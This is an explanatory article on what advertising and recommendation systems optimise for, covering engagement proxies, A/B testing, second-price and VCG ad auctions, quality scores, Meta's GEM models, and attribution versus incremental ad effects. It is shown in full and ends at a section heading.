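# What advertising and recommendation algorithms optimise for, and what changes when the objective changes

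## What is an objective function, and where does it sit in an advertising business?

Advertising platforms offer people something they want to use, such as search, social media, video or a shop, and sell advertisers the chance to appear in it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is among the largest. Ads brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Software chooses what each of Meta's 3.6 billion daily users sees. Whenever somebody opens one of the apps, it gathers candidate posts and ads, computes a number for each and shows those with the highest numbers. Engineers call the software that picks posts, videos or products a recommender system, and the software that picks ads works in much the same way.

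An objective function is the quantity that engineers design an automated system to maximise. For a chess program it might be the probability of winning, which is exactly what the programmer wants. A platform may want to maximise value to the user or profit over the next ten years, but its servers cannot record either by the end of the day, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want.

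The usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Some earlier recommenders used ratings instead. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix's early systems used star ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI on its September 2020 workshop, recounts that most people would not rate everything they read or watched. Designers therefore turned to what users were already doing.

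An objective often has several ingredients. A weight is the number designers multiply an ingredient by before adding it to the others. If a comment has weight 10 and a like has weight 1, one extra comment makes up for ten lost likes. A constraint is a limit that must hold however much breaking it would improve the rest of the objective. Suppose R is revenue and S is some measure of user satisfaction. If the objective is "maximise R + 3S", a large enough gain in revenue outweighs any loss of satisfaction. If it is "maximise R, provided that S does not fall below today's level", no gain in revenue justifies letting S fall below that level. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call the first a soft constraint and the second a hard constraint. They favour soft constraints for fairness towards users and creators, because a rule that binds at every recommendation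 may substantially reduce engagement in the short run.

According to Goodhart's law, a proxy becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once it becomes a target. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article. Clickbait, as Partnership on AI puts it, "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". The problem grows with the power of the system. Harry Shum, then head of research and development at Microsoft's search engine Bing, observed in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that the choice of surrogate measure strongly shapes the results once the machine learning is powerful enough. A plausible reason is that weak optimisation mostly finds results that are good by any measure, while strong optimisation also finds results that are good only by the chosen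 measure.

### Training loss, ranking score and launch metric

Someone who says that a platform "optimises for clicks" may be talking about any of three quantities, and it matters which.

Engineers train the prediction model on records of past impressions (an impression is one showing of one ad to one person) to estimate the probability p that a given person will click. The training loss penalises the model's errors. A common choice, binary cross-entropy, is −ln p if the person clicked and −ln(1 − p) if not. A forecast of 2% therefore gives a loss of 0.02 when no click follows and 3.9 when one does. If two people in a hundred click, a forecast of 2% gives the lowest average loss. The loss doesn't reward clicks, so a model that correctly forecasts that hardly anyone will click does very well. A model can also have more than one loss. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*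 (2025) describes a model for the online shop OTTO, trained with one loss for which item a shopper clicks and another for whether the shopper orders it.

Clicks become a goal only in the ranking score, the single number used to order the candidates. For ads, the core of this score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted action rate, which is the model's estimate of the probability that this person will click, buy or do whatever else the advertiser pays for. The product is the expected revenue per impression. Suppose one shop bids $2 per click and its ad has a predicted 1% chance of a click, while another bids 50 cents and its ad has a predicted 3% chance. The expected revenue is 2 cents for the first ad and 1.5 cents for the second, so the first ad appears. If the score were the click probability alone, the second ad would appear instead.

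A company uses its launch metric to decide whether a new version of the system should replace the old one. The metric might be revenue per user, orders, or visits per user, and the code that ranks the ads need not contain it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), written at Microsoft, calls it the overall evaluation criterion and says it drives the "go/no-go decisions for ideas".

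Improving one of these quantities does not guarantee an improvement in another. A better click model can feed a badly chosen score, and a change that looks good on stored data can do less well than expected with live users. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), a paper on ranking in an online marketplace, measures the shortfall with a "transfer rate", which is the sales uplift observed among live users divided by the uplift calculated beforehand.

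### How the A/B test steers the rest

Companies measure the launch metric with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the current version or the new one, then compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. Kohavi and colleagues describe a simple case in which a Microsoft property site tested six designs of a "Find a home" box, using average revenue per user as the criterion. The winning design raised revenue by almost 10%. Companies run these tests because intuition is a poor guide to what will work: only a third of the ideas that Microsoft had tested by then improved the metric they were meant to improve.

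By 2016 Bing was running about 300 to 500 experiments at a time, with each user in more than thirty of them (Dmitriev, 2016). Since then, software has also begun to propose the changes. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes such a system at DASHEN, the gaming-community app of the Chinese company NetEase. Language-model agents suggest changes to the recommender, write the code, train the altered model and score it on stored data. Engineers then choose which candidates go to an A/B test, and a meeting called Launch Review decides which of those reach all users. Over several months the system completed 1,586 evaluations, and nine Launch Reviews recorded gains among live users in measures such as time spent on content. Protected metrics are hard constraints, so a candidate that damages one fails even if its main score is excellent.

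This filter lets the launch metric shape the ranking system even when the metric doesn't appear in the ranking code. Suppose a company's engineers try a hundred changes a year, each meant to improve the quality of the feed, and keep only those that raise time spent. After a few years, the feed will be good at holding people's time, though nobody set out to build such a feed and the ranking code may never mention time. The engineers will have kept or dropped losses, weights and model designs according to their effect on time spent.

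The filter also lets errors through. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 25 of every thousand changes that have no effect will look like improvements. Zhang and colleagues found a related fault in their automated loop, at the stage where it scores changes on stored data. When the system accepts a change that scored well by chance, the altered model becomes the baseline for later trials, and a series of these false gains looks like steady progress.

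A launch metric that rewards the wrong outcome does more damage than noise, and collecting more data doesn't fix it. Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked relevant by comparison. Two of the company's long-term goals were to increase its share of all queries and its revenue per search, so a naive reading of the results would have favoured launching the bug. Kohavi and colleagues argue against this because such users would eventually switch to a competitor. The experiment could not show this loss because its design fixes the number of users in each group.

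They split the goal into parts. Monthly queries equal users × sessions per user × queries per session, where a session is one continuous spell of searching. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back, and queries per session should fall, provided people finish what they came to do. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, and Bing (2013) describes an ad test under the rule that revenue per user must go up without harm to key engagement metrics. The new layout, with extra links inside each ad, raised revenue but worsened the user metrics, so in that form it broke the rule. Sessions are still used as a measure. In July 2026 Meta said that its largest single ranking improvement to Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised sessions on Instagram by 0.15%.

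### Four parties, one ranking

Users want to find, learn or enjoy something, and preferably not regret the time afterwards. Advertisers want sales that are worth more than the ads cost. The people who post, whether friends, professional creators or shops, want an audience, and many of them make their living from it. The platform wants income, both this quarter and in later years, which it can earn only while the other three groups keep using it. Their interests overlap a good deal, but they conflict over what should fill the limited space on a screen.

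*Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports this conflict in tests at a food-delivery company. The company's new ranker personalised the listings of restaurants and shops more than the old one had, and the company judged it by how often users placed an order and how often they tried a store for the first time. In a three-week test across all the company's countries, the final version lowered advertising revenue by 0.43%. The paper attributes the drop to the ordinary listings having become better than the ads, which still depended on a variant of the older ranker. The company rolled the new version out to everyone, but the same test would have counted against it if ad revenue had been the launch metric.

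The marketplace in *Let the Agent Steer* tracks outcomes for the different parties together. Its main measure is total sales, followed by orders, ad revenue, a composite of advertisers' return on their spending, and clicks on unpaid listings. These measures reflect shoppers' interests only through what shoppers click and buy.

### From attention to revenue

A platform's advertising revenue is a product of four factors:

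ad revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

Multiplying the first three gives the number of impressions. Ads per unit of time is one way to express ad load, the number or share of ads among the items a user sees. The table shows figures for an invented platform with a million daily users.

| | Minutes per user per day | Ads per minute | Price per ad | Revenue per day |
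|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 0.5 | 1 cent | $150,000 |
| A more absorbing feed | 33 | 0.5 | 1 cent | $165,000 |
| The same feed, but users respond less to ads | 33 | 0.5 | 0.9 cents | $148,500 |
| More ads | 30 | 0.6 | 1 cent | $180,000 |
| More ads, and users cut their time | 24 | 0.6 | 1 cent | $144,000 |

With the other factors constant, 10% more time brings 10% more revenue, which makes engagement a reasonable proxy for revenue. But revenue may not rise with engagement if people ignore ads during the extra minutes, because advertisers then pay less for that time. The two can also diverge when the platform raises its ad load, which brings in more money immediately but may drive people away later. In the table, the higher ad load breaks even at 25 minutes. A short test would probably capture the immediate revenue gain but miss much of the later decline in use.

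Meta's accounts follow the same arithmetic. Meta (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 impressions rose by 10% on the year before and the average price per ad by 14%. Together these imply that ad revenue grew by about 25%, close to the 26% rise in total revenue. Daily users grew by only 3%, so most of the extra impressions came from showing each person more ads, through longer use, a higher ad load or both. Meta attributed the previous quarter's growth in impressions to engagement, users and "ad load optimizations". A minute of attention also earns more in some places than in others. Meta said that many of that quarter's new impressions came from regions and parts of its apps that earn less, which held the average price down.

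Meta also tells investors that ranking drives the time factor. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Meta credits better recommendations with 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-based network. Outsiders cannot check these attributions. The product of four factors does not include costs. For example, in August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general over litigation about social media and teenagers' mental health, and took a $9.89 billion charge for it in the third quarter.

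### The standing example in AI alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers in the field worry mainly that a capable machine will pursue a proxy for what people want and produce bad results that nobody intended. Recommender systems are an example already in daily use. They have billions of users and an explicit objective that is an admittedly imperfect proxy. Partnership on AI's reading list includes both Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on controlling AI in general, and a 2020 paper by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell that connects alignment to the engineering of recommenders.

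Advertising money cannot be the whole explanation for why recommendation systems favour engagement. Engagement also dominated recommendation at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC when Partnership on AI wrote, because nobody uses a system that nobody engages with. A critic who wants to say how far a feed departs from what its users want also needs some measure of what they want, which engineers lacked when they settled for clicks.

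## How does an ad platform choose which ad to show?

Each time a platform has an ad space to fill, its software collects the ads that could go there, predicts how the person viewing the page or app would respond to each, and computes a ranking score for each. It then shows the ad with the highest score and calculates what the advertiser owes. According to *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), a post by Meta's engineers, ad systems must retrieve and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds, and they process millions of candidates per second.

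### From a pool of ads to a prediction

Advertisers do some of the narrowing themselves. Instagram tells its users that the ads they see depend mainly on the audience each advertiser selected and the result of an auction. Within that audience, the scores determine who sees the ad, which can skew delivery towards some groups. On a search engine, advertisers choose keywords, so a travel agent who has bid on "Hawaii" competes when somebody searches for that word.

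The platform's most accurate prediction model would usually take too long to run on every remaining ad, so a faster, less accurate model first picks a shortlist. Engineers call this step candidate retrieval. Later steps choose only from the shortlist, so they can't recover a good ad that it leaves out.

A more accurate model then predicts the action rate for each ad on the shortlist, which gives the core of the ranking score:

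expected revenue per impression = bid per action × predicted action rate

Multiplying by a thousand gives the figure per thousand impressions, which is easier to read. The formula lets the platform compare bids from advertisers who want different things. A $2 bid for a click with a 2% chance is worth $40 per thousand impressions, and so is a $40 bid for a purchase with a 0.1% chance.

To choose the right ad, the platform needs calibrated click probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the impressions given a 2% chance of a click must end in one. A model that ranks ads correctly by likelihood of a click can still produce the wrong winner. Suppose ad A has a bid of $5 a click and a true click rate of 0.5%, while ad B has a bid of $2 and a true rate of 2%. A is worth $25 per thousand impressions and B is worth $40. If the model predicts 1% for A and 2% for B, it still correctly ranks B as more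 likely to be clicked, but A wins with a score of $50 to B's $40.

Even an error that is the same for every ad does harm. If a model doubles every probability, the ads stay in the same order, but every score is twice what it should be. Ads that should fall below the platform's minimum score now pass it, and any fixed sum the platform subtracts for annoying users counts for half as much.

Calibration is hard because clicks are rare and purchases are rarer. At a true click rate of 0.5%, a thousand impressions bring five clicks on average, but an ad could easily get three or seven by chance. With a bid of $5, it would look worth $15 or $35 per thousand impressions. The auction also favours ads whose click rates the model has overestimated, so a model can be accurate on average over all the candidates and still overestimate the winners' click rates.

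### From the highest bid to the highest expected revenue

From 1994, websites mostly sold ads by the impression, typically a thousand at a time, under individually negotiated contracts with a minimum of a few thousand dollars a month. A site earned the same whether or not anybody clicked. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) traces the move away from this model to 1997, when GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo, began letting advertisers bid for keywords and charging them only when somebody clicked.

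Charging by the click shifted the risk of an ignored ad from the advertiser to the seller, which earns nothing if nobody clicks. Overture nevertheless ranked ads by bid alone, which maximises the price of a click but ignores how many clicks each ad will get. An advertiser with a high bid and an unappealing ad could therefore hold the top position while paying the seller little.

Google launched its own pay-per-click system, AdWords Select, in February 2002. It ranked ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which at first was the estimated click rate. This product is the expected revenue from showing the ad once, so Google had changed the objective from price per click to revenue per impression. Yahoo still ranked ads by bid alone when Edelman and colleagues wrote in 2006, but it later added ad quality to its ranking.

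An example with three ads and one space shows how much the choice matters. The last column subtracts $15 per thousand impressions from ad B because users find it annoying.

| Ad | Bid per click | Click rate | Expected revenue per thousand impressions | Score with the deduction from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 0.5% | $25 | $25 |
| B | $2 | 2% | $40 | $25 |
| C | $1 | 3% | $30 | $30 |

A wins if the platform ranks by bid, B wins if it ranks by expected revenue, and C wins if it includes the deduction for annoyance. The advertisers, the users and the prediction model are the same in all three cases.

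### What the winner pays

Overture at first charged each advertiser the amount it bid, which made the market unstable. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two positions, which receive 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a position. The first then needs to bid only $2.02 to get the top position, so the second raises its bid to $2.03, the first goes to $2.04, and so on. Once the top position costs a little over $3, the second advertiser gains more by dropping back to $2.01, and bids start rising again.

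Advertisers bought software robots to keep up. If only the first advertiser has a robot, the others gain nothing by bidding more. In that case, the search engine earns at most about $2.02 a click, no matter how much the top two advertisers value each click.

Google's answer was the generalised second-price auction. Each advertiser pays the smallest amount per click that keeps its score above that of the advertiser below:

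price per click = (next advertiser's bid × next advertiser's quality score) ÷ own quality score

In the three-ad example, with click rates as the quality scores, B pays $1 × 3% ÷ 2%, or $1.50 a click. (The formula leaves out a small increment, typically one cent.) B gets twenty clicks per thousand impressions, so the platform collects $30, which equals C's score, rather than B's winning score of $40. The expected revenue calculated from the winner's bid is therefore the most the platform can expect to earn from that ad. If the platform ranked ads by bid alone and charged the winner the next-highest bid, as Yahoo did in 2006, A would win and pay $2 for each of its five clicks, or $10 in total.

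With a single space, this rule is the same as an older one from economic theory, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, but the two differ when there are several positions. Under VCG, an advertiser pays for the loss its presence causes the others. In the example with three advertisers, suppose each bids what a click is worth to it. If the first advertiser were absent, the second would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the third would gain a position with 100 clicks worth $2 each. The first advertiser therefore pays $400 + $200 = $600 an hour. Under the generalised second-price rule, it pays the second advertiser's bid of $4 on all 200 clicks, or $800 an hour. The second advertiser pays $200 an hour under either rule.

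For positions numbered from the top, the VCG payment can be worked out from the bottom upwards:

payment for a position = (its clicks − clicks of the next position) × next advertiser's bid + payment for the next position

For the same bids, an advertiser never pays less under the second-price rule than under VCG. But the second-price rule gives advertisers a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them, so the bids will not stay the same. Edelman and colleagues show this by changing the second position to 199 clicks, almost as many as the first. If everyone bids their full value, the first advertiser pays $4 a click and keeps ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200. If it bids only $3, it drops to the second position, pays $2 a click and keeps ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592. Under VCG, it would do better to bid its full value, because the top position would cost it $402 and leave it $1,598, compared with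 $1,592 from the second.

Google's auction did not guarantee that bidders would do best by bidding their true value, even though that is the best-known result of the "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" Google cited in its marketing at the time.

Edelman and colleagues studied where bids would settle by looking for stable outcomes, in which no advertiser would want to trade places with the one directly above. In one of these outcomes, advertisers pay exactly what they would under VCG. In the example with 200 and 199 clicks, the second advertiser then bids about $2.01 per click, although a click is worth $4 to it, and the first pays $402 in total. This is the best stable outcome for advertisers and the worst for the search engine, so the second-price rule should bring in at least as much as VCG once bids have settled.

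The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that advertisers have learned what a click is worth to their rivals. However, Hal Varian, an economist who worked with Google, independently derived the same kind of equilibrium and compared it with Google's auction data. According to Edelman and colleagues, he found in 2006 that it described the basic properties of the prices "reasonably accurately".

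Google and Yahoo did not adopt VCG, although it would have spared advertisers from having to bid strategically. Edelman and colleagues suggest that VCG was hard to explain to people who buy ads, and that switching systems would have been costly. Revenue might also have fallen at first, because advertisers might have been slow to raise their bids. By 2005 second-price auctions were bringing in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue, so a mistake would have been expensive. Many advertisers now let the platform's software set their bids, so automated bidding handles much of the strategy that people used to work out themselves.

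### What a quality term does

Expected revenue reflects the user's interests only to the extent that they show up in clicks or purchases. Google and Meta both add other factors to it when ranking ads.

Meta's version appears in *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, an undated guide for advertisers:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + user value

The estimated action rate is the same as the predicted action rate. User value includes the ad's quality, people's experience after they click, their positive and negative reactions (predicted and actual) and how often the ad has been repeated. The ad with the highest score wins. Instagram's help page describes the same calculation and calls the result a "total value score".

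The formula adds user value to an amount of money, so user value is in effect measured in money too. Whoever sets its scale decides how much revenue the platform will give up to spare a user a bad ad. In the three-ad example, a deduction of $15 is enough to replace B with C. C has to beat a score of $25 with thirty clicks per thousand impressions, so its advertiser pays 83 cents a click. The platform collects $25 per thousand impressions instead of the $30 it would have collected from B, so it gives up $5.

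A smaller deduction raises the platform's revenue, but users still see the same annoying ad. If the platform takes only $8 off B's score, B still wins, by $32 to $30. Its price rises from $1.50 to $1.90 a click, because it has to make up for the deduction to stay ahead of C. The platform collects $38 per thousand impressions, $8 more than it would have collected without any quality term. With bids fixed, every deduction below $10 has this effect, and B disappears only when the deduction is above $10. The same arithmetic applies to a surcharge on advertisers whom a platform suspects of fraud, if the surcharge is too small to drive them out.

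Outsiders can't tell much about how well the quality term protects users just from knowing that the formula includes one. The protection depends heavily on the term's size, and the guide gives no scale for user value. It would help to know how often the ad with the highest expected revenue loses to another because of user value, and how much revenue Meta gives up as a result.

Google calls its score Ad Rank. According to Google's *About Ad Rank*, a help page for advertisers, the score depends on six factors:

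- the bid
- the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to
- minimum scores, which Google calls thresholds
- how close the competing ads are to one another
- the context of the search, such as the search terms, location, device and time
- the expected effect of extras such as a phone number or additional links

Google gives no formula or weights for Ad Rank. Its simplified example has seven advertisers with Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. An ad needs at least 0 to appear anywhere on the page and at least 40 to appear above the search results, so two ads appear at the top, two lower down and three not at all. A bid multiplied by a probability can't be negative, so if the example is accurate on this point, Ad Rank is no longer simply that product, as it was in 2002, and must subtract something.

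An ad below the minimum threshold does not appear, even if the space would otherwise stay empty. Above the threshold, quality is one of several factors, and a higher bid can make up for a worse ad.

"Quality" on these pages also overlaps with revenue. Google's quality measurements can include the expected click rate, and Meta's user value includes positive reactions to the ad. An ad that people like to click may therefore gain twice, because clicks bring in money and also count as a sign of quality. The separate allowance for users' interests is smaller than the name suggests, but how much smaller depends on weights that the companies don't publish.

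### Raising the price while the winner stays the same

The second-price formula also leaves the platform a good deal of control over prices, because the platform sets the quality scores and the minimums. In the three-ad example without any deduction, B pays $1.50 because C has a click rate of 3%. If the platform credits C with 3.5%, B still wins, but its price rises to $1.75. Engineers call one version of this "squashing", which compresses the differences between the ads' predicted click rates so that the runner-up comes closer to the winner. A minimum score of $36 per thousand would similarly raise B's price, to $1.80.

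Google also adjusts for the gap between two ads, according to its help page. As the gap grows, the higher-ranking ad becomes more likely to win, but its advertiser may have to pay more per click in return. This differs from the rule that Edelman and colleagues described in 2006, under which the winner's price depends on the ad below and stays the same however high the winner bids. If the gap affects the price, an advertiser that raises its bid may have to pay more for a position it already held.

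These details became evidence in the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. On 5 August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had monopoly power over text ads on general search engines and had used it to profitably raise prices "substantially above the competitive level" (excerpted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*).

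The Justice Department argued at trial that Google did this partly by adjusting the auction itself, through squashing and through randomly swapping advertisers with similar scores. Google replied that its ads had improved, so advertisers were getting more for their money. The court did not accept that the prices were competitive or that the ads had only improved. It found that text ads had become worse for advertisers in two ways. Google gave them less information about the searches that triggered their ads, and it no longer let them opt out of keyword matching, which enters ads for searches other than the exact words the advertiser chose. The second change probably affects prices too, since matching brings more bidders into each auction and the winner's price depends on the strongest losing bidder.

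In a competitive market, advertisers who faced a higher price for the same clicks would take their budgets elsewhere, and the platform would lose money. The court's finding that Google raised prices "profitably" implies that too few advertisers left to make the increases unprofitable. The case then moved on to remedies, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), filed on 2 September 2025, addresses.

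### Meta's new prediction models

Meta's recent engineering work has focused mainly on the predicted action rate. Almost everything outsiders know about this work comes from the company's engineers, who have an interest in telling advertisers that it is effective.

The central model is GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), which Meta (2025) describes as a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and then put to many uses. It learns from how people behave towards both ads and ordinary posts, using histories that can include thousands of clicks, views and other events per person. Earlier models first compressed each history into a short summary, which could lose useful detail. GEM keeps the full sequence available while it learns how a person's history and characteristics interact with an ad's characteristics.

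Meta uses GEM to train hundreds of smaller models, which score most of the ads. Each smaller model covers a particular part of Meta's apps and is fast enough to run when somebody opens a page. The main training technique is knowledge distillation, in which a small model is trained to reproduce a large model's predictions. These predictions can be out of date by the time the small model is trained on them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them using the latest recorded outcomes. Data from one app can also improve predictions for another. For example, responses to video ads on Instagram can improve predictions for the Facebook feed, although each small model keeps its own objective, such as clicks or purchases.

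Trade publications describe two companion systems, Andromeda and Lattice, in slightly different ways. Search Engine Land says Andromeda decides which ads "make it onto the shelf", which would make it the retrieval step, and GEM then shapes which of them Meta features. Social Media Today calls Andromeda a personalisation model that keeps ads relevant to each user's history and interests, and describes Lattice as the "ad library" that powers the ranking. The accounts are compatible if Andromeda personalises the shortlist and Lattice supports the scoring that follows, but neither is precise enough to confirm this.

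Meta claims that GEM raised ad conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants) by 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. It also says that, for the same amount of data and computing, the new design improves ad performance four times as much as Meta's original ranking models did, and that changes in the third quarter doubled the benefit of adding more data and computing. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that in twelve months the company quadrupled the computation used to train GEM, and that it now trains the model on several thousand of the latest processors.

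None of this requires changing the total value formula. If the predictions improve while the formula stays the same, the platform gets better at finding ads that score highly under the formula, and any mistake in the weight on user value matters more. Meta's engineers say that GEM serves "both user and advertiser objectives", but the gains they quantify are in conversions. They also expect GEM to lead eventually to a single model that ranks posts and ads together, which would make it even more important how a user's interest in a post is weighed against an advertiser's money.

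The conversion figures also don't measure how many of the extra purchases the ads caused, because a model that gets better at predicting who will buy also gets better at finding people who would have bought anyway.

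## Does the system count revenue it caused, and over what period?

Before an ad platform can act on a shop's request to maximise revenue, somebody has to decide whose revenue to count, whether to include sales that would have happened without the ad, and what period to measure. These decisions change which ads people see.

### Whose revenue the bidding software maximises

With automated bidding, the advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as an average cost of $20 per purchase or $5 of sales for every dollar spent on ads, and software works out a bid for each impression. A simple version multiplies the target cost by the predicted action rate, so with a $20 target it bids 60 cents to reach somebody with a 3% chance of buying. If purchases are costing only $15, it raises its bids, and if most of the day's budget has gone by noon, it lowers them. *Scalable Multi-Objective Optimization in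 Programmatic Advertising via Feedback Control* (2021) divides this work among three subsystems, which value each impression, keep the campaign within its limits, and reduce the bid where the advertiser would otherwise overpay.

The company that sells ad space on a large platform often runs the bidding software too. *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a bidder that "optimizes solely for the buyer's interest". Even a bidder designed this way can favour the seller if the advertiser gives it the wrong goal.

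A hypothetical shop makes $25 on each purchase before paying for ads. The software can get it 100 purchases at $15 each, and another 50 at $30 each. If the shop asks for as many purchases as possible at an average cost of $20, the software buys all 150, because $3,000 for 150 purchases is $20 each. The platform collects $3,000 instead of the $1,500 it would have collected for the first 100. The shop's profit falls from $1,000 to $750, because it loses $5 on each of the last 50 purchases. If the shop had asked for maximum profit, the software would have stopped at 100.

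Meta now lets advertisers base their target return on profit margin rather than total sales, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*. This helps a shop that earns far more on some products than on others. But a target for the average return still allows the software to win some sales at a loss, as long as sales that cost less to win make up for them.

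### Purchases the ad caused

To count purchases, the platform needs an attribution rule, which credits a purchase to an ad that the buyer saw or clicked beforehand. *Beyond Last Click*, a guide by the marketing agency Logical Position, describes Meta's default rule. A purchase counts if the buyer clicked an ad in the previous seven days or saw one in the previous day. The credit goes to the most recent ad the buyer clicked, or to the most recent ad they saw if they clicked none. The rule does not account for what the buyer would have done without the ad.

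That omission can reverse the system's ranking of people by value. Suppose person X, who perhaps already has the product in their basket, buys with probability 10% without the ad and 10.5% with it. Person Y buys with probability 1% without the ad and 3% with it. The table shows the results for a thousand people of each kind. Each person sees the ad once, at a cost of 30 cents, and the shop makes $20 on each purchase. For simplicity, the platform credits the ad with every purchase.

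| | 1,000 people like X | 1,000 people like Y |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases credited to the ad | 105 | 30 |
| Purchases that would have happened anyway | 100 | 10 |
| Purchases the ad caused | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of the ads | $300 | $300 |
| Cost per credited purchase | $2.86 | $10 |
| Cost per purchase caused | $60 | $15 |
| Apparent profit from the ads | $1,800 | $300 |
| Actual profit from the ads | −$200 | $100 |

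A bidder that maximises attributed purchases would pay up to $2.10 to reach X and 60 cents to reach Y. If it maximised incremental purchases (those the ad caused), it would pay at most 10 cents for X and 40 cents for Y, so at a price of 30 cents it would buy only Y.

The platform collects $300 from either group, so it loses nothing by showing the ad to people like X unless the shop finds out and cuts its spending. eBay found out through large field experiments on its search ads, which Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. The clearest case was brand keywords, which trigger an ad when somebody searches for the company by name. A person who types "eBay" into a search engine is an extreme version of X, since the unpaid results probably include a link to eBay too.

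eBay stopped buying these ads on Microsoft's MSN but continued to buy them on Google, so the researchers could use the Google traffic to allow for seasonal changes. Before that adjustment, clicks from MSN to eBay fell by 5.6%, according to Blake and colleagues' supplement to the paper. The ads had no measurable short-term benefit. On other keywords, ads did influence new and infrequent users. But most of the money went on frequent users, whose purchases the ads did not affect, and the average return was negative.

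eBay was already a household name, so a little-known company would probably waste less. Lewis and Wong (2022), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, point to experiments at Yahoo and Google in which ads had significant and possibly profitable effects on sales.

### Bidding on the incremental effect

Lewis and Wong, who developed their method at Netflix, propose that advertisers bid on the incremental effect directly. Their simplest model is

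y = α + βx + ε

where y is a person's purchases, x is the number of ads the person saw, α is what the person would have bought without ads, β is the amount each ad adds, and ε is random variation. The most an advertiser should pay for an impression is β times the profit on a purchase. The baseline α does not affect the bid. A thousand extra purchases are worth the same to a shop that would otherwise have sold 1,000 items as to one that would have sold 10,000.

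The baseline does matter for attribution. Lewis and Wong credit the ads with βx ÷ (α + βx) of each purchase, which they call the incrementality share. The share is 0.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 5%, for X and 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%, for Y.

An advertiser can use these shares to redirect bidding software that it does not control. The advertiser reports each purchase by someone like X as about 0.05 of a purchase and each purchase by someone like Y as about 0.67. The software still maximises the total reported to it, but it now values showing the ad to X at 0.5% of a purchase and to Y at 2%, which are the ad's true effects.

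β is difficult to estimate. If the software shows ads mostly to people like X, 10.5% of those who see the ad buy, compared with 1% of those who don't, who are mostly like Y. A simple comparison would put the ad's effect at 9.5 percentage points, although it adds only half a point for X. Lewis and Wong therefore randomise some of the bids, so that chance partly decides who sees the ad. They also let each ad's effect fade over time. For example, half of it might come on the first day and a quarter on the second.

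Randomising costs money, because the advertiser sometimes misses people like Y and sometimes pays for people like X. It also takes a lot of data. A simple experiment needs about 58,000 people who see the ad and as many who do not to have an 80% chance of detecting X's half-point effect at the usual 95% confidence level. For Y's effect, it needs fewer than 800 in each group. To limit the cost, Lewis and Wong recommend randomising only where it would reduce uncertainty about how much to bid. They test their estimation technique in a simulation, so the size of the gain in live campaigns is still unknown.

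### Tests that compare different audiences

An advertiser can use a lift test to check whether a campaign increases purchases. The platform randomly excludes some users from the campaign and compares their purchases with those of users who were eligible to see the ads. Platforms also offer advertisers A/B tests of one ad against another. Unlike in the A/B tests that companies run on their own products, the delivery system decides which users within each group see the ad, and it targets a different audience for each ad.

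Stone, in *Market Researchers and Online Advertisers, Are A-B Tests Leading You Astray?*, gives the example of a landscaping company whose designs save water. Suppose it tests an ad about saving water against one about attractive gardens. Keen gardeners click on either ad 4% of the time, and other people 1% of the time. If gardeners make up 80% of the audience for the first ad and 20% for the second, the click rates will be 3.4% and 1.6%. The company will conclude that saving water is the better message, although the ads are equally good.

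Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery and demonstrate it with a test they ran on a major ad platform. Advertisers cannot correct for it because they cannot see how the users shown each ad differ. An A/B test may still help an advertiser choose which ad to run on the same platform, where the same system will pick the audience, but it is a poor guide to which message people find more persuasive. Researchers have also made the mistake of using the tests that way. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, set out how marketing scholars should conduct and report such studies.

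### Meta's incremental option

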